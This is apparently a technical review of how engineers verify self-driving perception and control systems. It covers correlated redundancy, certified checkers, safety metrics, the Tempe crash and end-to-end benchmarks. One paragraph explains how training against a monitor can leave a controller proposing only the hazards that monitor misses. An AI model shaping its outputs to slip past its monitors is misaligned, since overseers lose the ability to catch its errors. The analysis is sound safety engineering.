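Two detectors that each miss one hazard in 10,000 will both miss one in 100 million if their errors are independent. If the second misses a tenth of the hazards that the first misses, they will both miss one in 100,000, and c is 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues express this through the correlation ρ between the errors, which is 0 for independent detectors and 1 for detectors that always fail together:

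P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

When p is small, even a weak correlation makes the first term far larger than the second. Redundancy then reduces testing by a factor of at most about 1/ρ. The table applies this to the 1.5 trillion images above, at the same €0.775 per label. The last two rows allow for a separate test set for each detector.

| Design | Images to label | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.5 trillion | €1.16 trillion |
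| Two detectors, independent errors | 52 million | €40 million |
| Two detectors, correlation of 0.01 | 37 billion | €29 billion |

Measured correlations are much higher than 0.01. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 when they learned from the same images and 0.58 when they learned from different ones. Changing the architecture barely affected the correlation. Penalising the networks for making the same mistakes reduced it to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles had an error correlation of about 0.25, which suggests that using different inputs lowers the correlation more than using different networks. These are toy problems, and physically different sensors could have less correlated errors.

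Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data on real sensors. They ran a camera-based detector and a lidar-based one on the same recorded drives and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each had found. The expected figures and values of c below follow from their counts:

| | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Expected if independent | c |
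|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 1.5 |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 1.8 |

The value of c can't be large when detectors miss this many objects, so it means little that these values look close to the 1.1 in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example. Even if the camera had missed every nearby object that the lidar missed, c would have been only 5.3. The camera actually missed a third of those objects, which is more informative. If the second of two much better detectors also missed a third of what the first missed, adding it would cut misses only threefold. The sensors do have different strengths, however. The share of objects that only the camera found was 16.8 per cent for traffic cones and 2.9 per cent for trucks.

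Mobileye's paper argues that different sensors fail in different ways even from the same cause. In fog, a camera may miss objects while a lidar reports objects that aren't there, and the voting scheme counts these as separate kinds of error. That argument doesn't cover faults in shared software or calibration. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes frozen or delayed frames that corrupt the data before the system combines it, and misaligned sensors that each appear to work normally. Combining sensor data early also makes the sensors dependent on each other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that a car with overlapping sensors may still be unable to drive with mud on one camera, because its software needs all of them. It recommends separate sensing channels, each good enough to drive on alone.

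Errors also persist over time. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame because of her unusual clothing, it will probably miss her in the next, so ten frames give it a much smaller chance of detecting her than ten independent attempts would. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for a perception component, therefore uses a different formula for each set of conditions to derive dangerous runs of errors from single-frame errors. Rain, for example, may disturb a series of position estimates and give the wrong speed for an oncoming car.

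A monitor may miss most of a controller's dangerous errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors on a vision system for landing aircraft, using measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Two monitors, which checked for unsuitable conditions and unfamiliar images, reduced the hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, leaving 63 per cent of it. Availability fell by 0.275, partly because the monitors rejected images that the vision system would have handled well.

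Training can also make a controller fail in the same cases as its monitor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which is about advanced AI in general, recommends monitoring methods unrelated to those used in training, because the monitor has to catch what training failed to remove. Suppose a controller makes 100 hazardous proposals and its monitor misses 10. If penalties for blocked proposals eliminate the 90 that the monitor caught, the controller makes only 10, but the monitor misses them all. Multiplying those 10 proposals by the old miss rate of 10 per cent would predict one failure instead of ten.

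Engineers can't easily check whether failures are independent, because they would need to observe joint failures, which are the rare events they hoped to avoid counting. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Test plans can allow for some dependence. Berk (2018) estimates sensors' error rates by comparing overlapping sensors, and *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* includes dependence when calculating how much test driving is needed. But engineers still have to estimate the amount of dependence from data or from a judgement about shared causes.

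### Proving a small checker correct

Engineers can rule out some failures by proof instead of statistical testing, but proof takes a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took 25 to 30 person-years to verify, and nobody has a complete specification for a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Jackson and colleagues want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, catches real dangers and doesn't brake needlessly. They argue that a conventional monitor for a car can't meet all three requirements, because even telling a snowflake from an obstacle takes complicated software.

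Certified Control leaves the complicated work to the main controller. The controller must supply a *certificate* with each proposed action, containing sensor readings that support the action. The sensor signs its readings so that the controller can select from them but not alter them. A small checker then tests whether the evidence is good enough.

To continue straight ahead in snow, the controller removes the laser reflections it attributes to snowflakes and submits the rest. The checker tests three conditions:

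1. Every remaining reflection comes from beyond the car's stopping distance.
2. The reflections extend across the full width and height of the lane.
3. No gap between neighbouring reflections exceeds a set limit.

Light that returns from beyond the stopping distance has travelled along a clear path. If all three conditions hold, the stopping distance contains no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes its reflections, the removal leaves a gap and the checker rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches.

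The checker has 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries have 2,162. The team proved the checker's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to verify the geometric argument for up to 100 reflections. The proof still holds after engineers retrain or replace the controller, which is a major advantage over test mileage.

However, the certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, or rule out a tall, thin obstacle. The laser scanner, the brakes and the low-level controller still have to work, and the system needs another way to locate the lane. A person standing at the kerb is outside the lane, so the checker would approve driving on even if she were about to step out. If the controller can't assemble a good certificate, it triggers an intervention even on a clear road, which may itself be dangerous.

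The checker's proof doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so engineers could check an end-to-end policy by adding a module that assembles certificates for it. Jackson and colleagues, however, assume that designers can justify the controller's decisions with a logical argument, and they contrast this approach with end-to-end learning.

### Simulation and fleet data

Developers of end-to-end systems can also reduce the testing burden, because the trials don't have to be ordinary driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car once every 10,000 kilometres, and the car may hit at most one every 100 million kilometres. It then has to avoid all but one in 10,000 of these pedestrians, and showing this takes 30,000 cases without a collision. Waiting for them on the road would take 300 million kilometres, no less than ordinary testing, but a simulator can produce them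 on demand. Engineers can then weight the results by how often such events really occur. They only need to count collisions, so the method works without readable outputs or labelled images.

A similar calculation appears in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle system works as designed but its design or abilities fall short. Betschinske and colleagues describe how a separated design can be used to extend it. An automatic emergency brake may often predict a collision wrongly but rarely act on the prediction. Engineers can measure how often the wrong predictions occur on the road and use recordings from older vehicles to estimate how often the decision stage would act on one. The method is valid only if the old and new vehicles make similar wrong predictions, and there is no established way to correct for a difference.

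Simulation is also easier to validate for a separated design. Engineers can test the planner on simulated lists of objects and the detector on real images. An end-to-end model needs simulated scenes that respond to its actions, with images realistic enough to produce the same mistakes as real ones. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including virtual test drives, and found that none could fully replace it.

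Fleet data makes testing more realistic. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, provide 300 million hours of recordings annually. But recordings made while people are driving allow only an open-loop test. Letting the model drive gives direct evidence for any design, but Gottschalk and colleagues warn that if developers skip the earlier risk assessment, the public bears the risk while that evidence accumulates.

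Each new version of an end-to-end model also needs new evidence. With a separated design, engineers who change only the planner may be able to keep their detector results. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes this kind of reuse. It tests perception on recordings of human drivers, assuming that any reasonable policy has only a minor effect on what the sensors record. The parked-car example in the previous section shows how that assumption could fail.

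### Standards and safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro and colleagues, describes Waymo's approach to safety cases as "methodology-agnostic". ISO 21448 also sets out a process that applies to every design. Engineers identify hazardous behaviour, set an acceptable rate for it, choose tests that can show the vehicle meets that rate in known and unknown scenarios, and monitor the vehicle after release. In the standard's example of needless emergency braking, the acceptable rate A comes from the frequency of human rear-end collisions. The test distance is −ln(α)/A, where α is the accepted chance of passing a system that exceeds A. With α at 5 per cent, the distance is about 3/A, which is equivalent to the 3/m bound given earlier.

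ISO 21448 recommends testing parts such as sensing and planning as well as the whole vehicle, but an end-to-end model without readable intermediate outputs can be tested only as part of the whole vehicle. The standard also lets engineers set easier targets for redundant channels if they analyse whether the channels share causes of failure. Labelling the parts separately isn't enough. Betschinske and colleagues say that the people doing this analysis should have access to the system's complete software and internal interfaces.

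Guidance on how much road testing is needed was still unsettled in 2025. A draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggested that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much as driver-assistance systems do. Betschinske and colleagues object that the usual calculation gives a test distance too long to be feasible for the self-driving cars.

A separate component also adds claims that the safety case has to support. For the aircraft-taxiing system described earlier, Asaadi and colleagues use a structured argument to connect the network's error distribution to the claim that the aircraft follows the centreline. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists ways the argument for a monitor can fail. For example, the monitor can become out of date as the sensors degrade or the surroundings change.

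Policies that continue to learn by reinforcement after release need a different safety argument because they change after engineers test them. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, propose arguing that the current configuration is safe, that each learned change keeps it safe, and that the system can otherwise move safely into a safe fallback state. They leave open how to choose the rewards and when to trigger the fallback. Freezing the policy before release removes the need to justify later changes, but engineers still have to show that the frozen version is safe.

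## Do good detector scores mean a safe system?

Knowing a detector's exact miss rate isn't enough to predict how often the whole system fails, because that also depends on what the controller does with each report. Suppose a camera takes three frames of a pedestrian before the car must start braking, and the detector finds her in 95 per cent of frames. The table gives the chance that the car fails to brake for her under three controller rules.

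| The car brakes if the detector finds her in | Errors independent between frames | Same error in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Any frame | 0.0125% | 5% |
| At least two frames | 0.725% | 5% |
| All three frames | 14.3% | 5% |

Recall is 95 per cent in every case, yet the highest failure rate is more than 1,000 times the lowest. A car that brakes on any detection fails only if the detector misses the person in all three frames, which has a probability of 0.05³ when errors are independent. A car that waits for three detections fails after a single miss, so its failure probability is 1 − 0.95³. If the same error lasts through all three frames, both rules fail equally often. Real detectors usually fall between the two columns.

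A designer might still require three detections to avoid false alarms. Suppose the detector reports a person in 1 per cent of frames of an empty road, again independently. A car that brakes on any detection will then brake needlessly in about 3 per cent of three-frame sequences, compared with one in a million for a car that brakes only after all three.

### From a confusion matrix to the chance of failure

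Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, show how to do this kind of calculation for more realistic controllers. In their example, a car drives along a road divided into 65 cells. A pedestrian, some other object, or nothing is on the pavement beside cell 57. If there is a pedestrian, the car must stop at cell 56. Otherwise, it must not stop there. In either case, it must never stop earlier. They write these requirements in linear temporal logic so that software can check them. This notation describes sequences of events using operators such as "always" and "eventually".

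At every step the detector labels what is on the pavement. Its confusion matrix gives the probability of each label:

| Label | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The controller treats the latest label as certainly correct. If the label is "nothing", the car speeds up until it reaches its maximum speed. If it is "object", the car slows to a speed of one cell per step. If it is "pedestrian", the car follows a plan for stopping at cell 56, which software derived from the requirements. Speed can change by only one unit per step. The calculation then has four steps:

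1. Choose what is really on the pavement, and read the probability of each label from that column of the matrix.
2. For every position and speed of the car, work out what the controller would do in response to each label.
3. Add the probability of each label to the transition it causes. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one.
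4. Use a program called a model checker to add up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

Suppose there is a pedestrian and the car is in cell 20 at speed 5. It moves to cell 25 whatever the label is. The label "object" slows it to 4, and "nothing" speeds it up to 6. If "pedestrian" also slows it to 4, the chain moves to cell 25 at speed 4 with probability 10/15 + 2/15 = 12/15, and at speed 6 with probability 3/15.

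A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 can stop at cell 56 only if it slows down at each of the next ten steps. In the first nine steps, the label "object" works as well as "pedestrian" because both slow the car, but only "pedestrian" stops it in the last. The chance of stopping is therefore (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 per cent. (The paper's figure of 0.895 has a misplaced decimal point.) A car with a maximum speed of 1 needs only the last label to be right, so the same detector would stop it 67 per cent of the time.

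A detector can mislabel a pedestrian as an object or as nothing, and accuracy and recall count these errors equally. For the fast car, the first error is harmless until the last step, but the second makes the car accelerate and miss its only chance to stop in the right place.

Badithela and colleagues then varied the detector's precision and recall for cars with a maximum speed of 5. Higher recall, with lower precision, made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was no pedestrian, which breaks another requirement. Needless stops were more common beside an object than beside an empty pavement, because the car had already slowed for the object and a few wrong labels were enough to halt it. Badithela and colleagues conclude that maximising either score alone cannot satisfy every requirement, although developers of safety-critical systems typically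 favour recall. The right balance depends on how likely each situation is and how much harm each kind of failure causes.

This method supports the separated design, because engineers who change the controller can recalculate the risk without collecting or labelling new images. But it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that nothing on the pavement moves, that one confusion matrix applies at every distance (although most detectors do better at close range), and that each error is independent of the one before. If the first label instead persisted for the whole approach, the fast car would stop 67 per cent of the time, not 9. When errors persist, assuming independence overstates the danger of this car but understates it for a car that brakes on any detection. Engineers therefore can't tell whether the assumption is cautious without knowing the controller.

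### Training a detector on the errors that matter

Engineers can train a detector to avoid the more dangerous errors in particular. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) start with a fixed controller and calculate a *risk function*, ρ(s, ε), which estimates how close the system will come to failure, on average, after a perception error ε in state s. The calculation needs a rough model of later perception errors. Because that model may be wrong, engineers can make the function more cautious by averaging over only the worst outcomes.

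They use the risk function in two ways. One is to add it to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, ŝ − s)

Here ŝ is the detector's estimate of the state and λ sets the weight of the added term. For example, a motor might have to keep a pendulum upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to one side, estimates of 0.4 and 0.0 are equally wrong by the ordinary measure. But the 0.4 estimate makes the controller push the pendulum back towards the centre, while the 0.0 estimate makes it do nothing. The added term penalises the 0.0 estimate more, so the remaining errors tend to be the less harmful ones.

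The other use is to choose training data. Each state gets a weight:

w(s) = highest ρ(s, ε) over all errors − ρ(s, 0)

The difference in outcome between the worst possible detector error and no error is small if the system is safe whatever the detector reports, or if failure is already inevitable. States where a correct report would prevent a failure get the most training images.

In the pendulum experiment, a run ended when the pendulum leaned too far or after 500 steps. With noisy images and 10,000 training examples, changing the loss raised the average time to failure from 234 steps to 492. With only 50 training examples, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to 500, with every trial reaching the maximum.

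Corso and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft and climbs or descends to avoid them. They trained the detectors on 10,000 images and ran 1,000 encounters. If the aircraft took no action, every encounter would end in a near-collision, defined as coming within 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally of the other aircraft. Changing the loss alone reduced near-collisions slightly, choosing the data alone reduced them by 33 per cent, and doing both reduced them by 37 per cent. The most heavily weighted images showed aircraft that were just far enough away to avoid. That distance resembles the last safe moment in reachability analysis, except that the calculation here uses a particular controller.

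These are good results for a method that changes neither the detector's architecture nor the controller. But the aircraft all flew in straight lines, and the risk function ignored false alarms on the grounds that they affect efficiency, not collisions. The 37 per cent figure therefore doesn't account for unnecessary manoeuvres. Corso and colleagues don't claim a safety guarantee, and their model doesn't cover detectors that combine information over time, as most trackers do.

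Using this method also means accepting part of the case for end-to-end training, that a detector should be trained to suit its controller. A detector trained for general accuracy can serve any controller, but this one suits the controller used to calculate its risks. If engineers replace that controller, they have to recalculate the risk function and may have to retrain the detector. The method keeps other advantages of separation. People can still check whether the detector is right about an aircraft being present, and the controller stays fixed while the detector learns, unlike in joint training. The weights also depend partly on how fast the aircraft can climb or descend, so some of what the detector learned would probably be useful with a similar controller.

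### Scores that weight dangerous misses

Engineers can also change how they score detectors without changing how they train them. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that missing one vehicle may be critical while missing another in the same scene makes no difference to safety. It proposes ranking detectors by Critical Average Precision, a score that takes this difference into account.

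In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025, first presented at a conference in 2020), Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues predict where each road user will be during the time the car needs to brake. If a missed object would come within a minimum safe distance, they estimate the harm of a collision from its speed and the type of road user. They multiply the detector's quality score by 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injuries, 0.5 if it risks serious ones, and 0 if a death is likely.

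In one recorded street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no false ones, giving it a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 56 per cent. But it missed a cyclist in the car's path, which reduced its safety score to 0. In a simulated rural scene with two objects, by contrast, a detector with a recall of only 14 per cent got a safety score of 0.79, because the object that it and the other detectors rarely found was too far away to matter.

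In December 2025, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, proposed a score that also covers the detection of lanes. Each object gets a weight:

weight = criticality × severity

Criticality depends mainly on t, the time in seconds until a collision:

criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3(t − 2.5)))

It is about 0.99 for a collision one second away, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents, which estimate, for example, the chance that a pedestrian of a given age will die if a car hits them at a given speed. In the final score, the worst case counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one and the second worst counts four times as much. This keeps a large number of easy detections from cancelling out one dangerous miss.

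In 159 scenarios that end in a collision, average precision was 0.996 and average recall was 0.950, but the average object safety score was only 0.697. The combined score, which includes lane detection, was 0.552, in the paper's "bad" band. In one scene, the detector missed a vehicle approaching an intersection from the left. The object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames as the vehicle came closer. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other vehicles.

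This shows that a high average can hide a dangerous miss, but it doesn't show how often real detectors make such misses. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors, which they could adjust to produce dangerous errors, and tested them only in scenarios with accidents. They also didn't test whether detectors with higher safety scores lead to fewer crashes when a planner uses their output. Neither their score nor Volk and colleagues' score depends on the planner, so both can be used before a planner exists, unlike the risk function. However, a planner could still respond badly to a detection that both scores count as correct.

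### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash on 18 March 2018 shows how this can happen. A test car with Uber's self-driving system was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) at night in Tempe, Arizona, as it approached a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car hit and killed her. She was not at a crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sets out how the system labelled her and where it predicted she would go:

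| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
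| 1.5 | Unknown | Not moving, partly in the car's path |

The sensors detected her more than 100 metres away. The system never labelled her a pedestrian, but much of the harm from the wrong labels came from how the next stage used them. That stage predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. Whenever her label changed, the stage discarded her earlier positions and treated her as stationary. When the label stayed the same for long enough, the stage assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every prediction put her outside the car's path, although she was walking towards it.

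A later stage added another delay. According to Smart Cities Dive, a news site, the system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second period in which it withheld planned braking while it checked the hazard and searched for another path, or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay left only 0.2 seconds before impact. The system was also designed not to brake hard if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

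The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by up to 5 metres per second squared each second, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph. The car was almost 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the left lane. A correct prediction at that point would have left enough room to stop. When the system placed her partly in the car's path a second later, the car was less than 30 metres away.

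If engineers had scored the detector only on whether it found an object, it would have received credit from 5.6 seconds before impact. Scoring its labels as well would have revealed its errors in labeling her. But no test of the detector alone could have revealed that the next stage would discard her earlier positions whenever the label changed, or that a later stage would wait one second before braking. Engineers would have had to feed realistic sequences of changing labels into the rest of the system to find those faults.

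The design was only part of the cause. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The NTSB also found that Uber removed a layer of redundancy by switching off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

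The crash is still evidence for one advantage of the separated design. Investigators could trace the failure from stage to stage because the system had recorded labels and predicted paths as well as braking. Uber could then change the faulty stages. Its revised software used an object's earlier positions even after the object's label changed. Uber, which had already studied the crash closely, told investigators that by its own estimate this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

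### How end-to-end models are scored

An end-to-end model without readable intermediate outputs has no confusion matrix, so developers have to score its actions or planned paths. The easiest way is to run it on recorded drives and measure *displacement error*, the average distance between the path it plans and the path the human driver took. If the driver moved 1.5 metres to the side to pass a cyclist, a model that plans to drive straight on would hit the cyclist but have an error of at most 1.5 metres, while a model that plans to stop safely behind the cyclist could have an error of 20 metres.

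A recording also can't show whether a model would recover from its own mistakes or how other road users would react to it. Guan and colleagues add that a model may score well by relying on the car's current speed and direction while making little use of its cameras, since most cars move roughly as they did a moment ago.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares two widely used benchmarks. NAVSIM tests planned paths on real recordings in which other road users don't react. Bench2Drive has models drive 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, with 44 kinds of interactive scenario. Among seven methods with results for both measures, displacement error had no correlation with the closed-loop driving score. With only seven methods, even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant, but earlier work by Dauner and colleagues reached the same conclusion.

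NAVSIM's own score does better, because it measures safety and progress instead of similarity to the human driver. It correlated positively with closed-loop driving, although some methods ranked differently on the two. The paper attributes this mainly to the trade-off between safety and progress. A very cautious model can look safe on a short recording but fail to complete a route. Progress along the route was the best single predictor of closed-loop success, which weakens the case for using open-loop scores as evidence of safety.

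UniAD's strong open-loop results were a poor guide to its closed-loop performance. In open-loop tests, its planned paths overlapped with recorded road users in less than 1 per cent of cases. In the closed-loop tests in *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a version of UniAD retrained for CARLA succeeded on only 36 per cent of routes with familiar kinds of scenario. The two tests use different data and different versions of the model, so closing the loop doesn't account for the whole gap.

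Closed-loop benchmarks can also overstate what a model has learned if the test repeats scenarios from its training. *Fail2Drive* therefore pairs 100 familiar routes with 100 that change one thing, such as the type of obstacle, while the location and traffic stay the same. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and a rule-based planner, running each three times:

| Model | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes |
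|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0, given true object positions | 92.4 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
| Rule-based planner, given true object positions | 97.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8 per cent relative to the familiar routes. Among the models that drive from sensor data, HiP-AD had the highest Bench2Drive score, but TransFuser++ did best on the changed routes. None of these benchmarks is large enough to establish the very low failure rates discussed in the previous section. Even a perfect result on 220 independent routes would only rule out a failure rate above about 1.4 per cent, and only for driving in that simulator. Guan and colleagues recommend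 testing models both on real recordings and in a reactive simulator, because each covers a weakness of the other.

Two of the planners tested in *Fail2Drive* received every object's true position from the simulator, as if from a perfect detector, so their results are also relevant to separated designs. One of them, the learned planner PlanT 2.0, still failed on 42 per cent of the changed routes. It did especially badly when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, with its combined score falling by 69.5 per cent. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the sizes and positions of objects in its training data. The other, a rule-based planner, succeeded on 95 per cent of the changed routes with the same kind of information, but the team had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so the comparison favours it.

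TransFuser++ failed in a similar way, although it wasn't given any positions. It learns to detect objects as a side task while it learns to plan, so people can compare its detections with its actions. On one blocked road, it correctly detected the vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed and crashed into it.

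## What is lost when detection is fixed before actions are chosen?

A detector can be right about what is on the road and still pass on too little for the next stage to choose well. The simplest case is a car that must either brake or carry on. Let C_f be the cost of a false alarm (braking for nothing) and C_m the cost of a miss (carrying on into a hazard). Suppose the probability of a hazard is p and braking prevents all the harm. Braking then costs (1 − p)C_f on average and carrying on costs pC_m, so the car should brake when

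p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If needless braking costs 1 and a collision costs 999, the threshold is 0.001. A classifier that reports "hazard" only when the probability exceeds 0.5 uses the right threshold only if both mistakes cost the same. Suppose the car makes 10,000 approaches to people at the kerb:

| Approaches | Probability of a hazard in each | Expected hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
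| 900 | 0.02 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 80 |

A planner that receives the probabilities brakes in the last two groups. It makes 902 needless stops and misses 0.9 hazards, for a total loss of about 1,800. A planner that brakes only when the classifier reports a hazard misses 18.9 hazards, for a loss of about 18,900. The best possible planner with only these reports brakes every time, because 0.19 per cent of the 9,900 approaches without a reported hazard are hazardous, which is above the threshold. Its loss is about 9,900, more than five times the loss with the probabilities.

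Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.001 would solve the problem here only because the penalties are fixed and there are just two actions. If a lorry is close behind, the penalty for needless braking might be 50, which would raise the threshold to 0.048. The car should then carry on past a person with a 0.02 chance of stepping out, but brake for the same person on an empty road.

Adding a third action also moves the threshold. Suppose easing off causes a loss of 0.1 when there is no hazard and prevents four-fifths of the harm when there is one. The car should then ease off when the probability of a hazard is above about 0.0001 and brake hard only when it is above 0.0045. Engineers could set the detector's thresholds in advance only if they knew every action the planner can take and the loss each would cause at the time.

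### What a calibrated probability leaves out

If the detector reports the probability itself, the planner can apply whichever threshold the situation requires. If that probability is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often hazards occur, the planner's expected losses are right on average, and no other rule that uses only the reported probability can do better. But if the detector reports 0.0005 when hazards occur in 0.5 per cent of cases, the planner carries on, with an average loss of 5 per approach, when braking would have meant a loss of 1.

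Training on a balanced dataset upsets calibration. The intrinsic-fear classifier described earlier, for example, trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states. If hazards make up half the training data but only one in 1,000 situations on the road, a reported probability of 0.5 corresponds to a real one of 0.001. A threshold of 0.5 would happen to suit a system for which missing a hazard is 999 times as bad as braking needlessly. But a planner that took the reported probabilities literally would brake far too often, so engineers have to correct the probabilities for the true frequency of hazards.

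Checking calibration near such a low threshold also takes a lot of data. By the 3/m bound given earlier, showing that hazards occur in less than one in 1,000 of the cases given a hazard probability of 0.0005 takes about 3,000 such cases with no hazards. Even if the detector is perfectly calibrated, 3,000 cases will include at least one hazard 78 per cent of the time, so the test usually needs more cases.

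A calibrated detector can still be uninformative. In the example above, a detector that reported 0.0099, the overall frequency of hazards, for every approach would be calibrated, but the planner would have to brake every time. Separate probabilities for each event also leave out how the events are related. If two people at the kerb each have a 0.1 chance of stepping out, the chance that at least one does is 0.19 if they act independently, but only 0.1 if they are walking together and would step out together.

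The planner may also need an estimate of whether the uncertainty will soon disappear. A probability of 0.01 might mean that a distant shape could be a person, in which case waiting is useful because the next few images will show what it is. It might also mean that a person in plain view could step out without warning, in which case waiting is dangerous. The probability of harm also depends on what the car does next, as the earlier braking examples showed, so the planner needs a probability for each candidate action.

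### When estimation and control can be designed apart

In one well-known case, a separate estimator loses nothing. Suppose the state x of a car, such as its position and speed across the lane, changes at each step according to

x_next = Ax + Bu + w

and the sensors measure y = Cx + v. Here u is the control, A, B and C are fixed matrices, and w and v are Gaussian noise. The cost is quadratic, which means it grows with the square of the car's deviation and the square of the control effort. The *separation principle* is that engineers can then design the best estimator without knowing the costs, and the best controller as if it could observe the state exactly. Connecting the two gives the best possible system. The estimator is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction from the model with each new measurement.

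The principle depends on two facts. First, the estimator knows which control the car applied and can subtract its effect exactly, so the estimation error depends only on the noise. No action can make the estimate better or worse. Second, if the estimated deviation is x̂ and the error has variance σ², the expected squared deviation is

x̂² + σ²

The controller can change only the first term, so it can ignore the uncertainty and needs no information about how accurate the estimate is.

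The second fact no longer holds when harm rises suddenly, as it does in a collision. Suppose a car needs 16 metres to stop and estimates that a person is 20 metres ahead. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of half a metre, the car almost certainly has room to stop. If the standard deviation is 5 metres, there is a 21 per cent chance that it doesn't. The best estimate is the same in both cases, but the car should brake sooner in the second.

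The first fact no longer holds when actions also gather information. Suppose there is a 0.002 chance that a parked van hides a person who is about to step out. With the costs used above, the expected cost is about 1 for braking and about 2 for carrying on. Moving half a metre to the side has a cost of 0.1 and lets the camera see behind the van in time to brake if necessary. Moving over is the best action, but a planner that treats the 0.002 as fixed will never choose it to get a better view. Control theorists call the general problem *dual control*, because each action affects both the system and what the controller can learn about it.

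In principle, a weaker form of separation loses nothing if the model is correct and the first stage passes on a complete probability distribution over possible states. This distribution contains everything that past observations can reveal about the current state, and the second stage can use it to plan for how each action will change later distributions. But planning over distributions takes too much computation for all but small problems, so designers pass on a summary and accept some loss.

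Even where the separation principle holds, the resulting system may be fragile. A continuous-time controller of this type that observes the state exactly stays stable if its actuator has anywhere from just over half to many times the expected effect. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that adding a Kalman filter removes any such guarantee. His example has only two state variables. When the costs and noise levels give the controller and the filter gains of 10 each, the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes.

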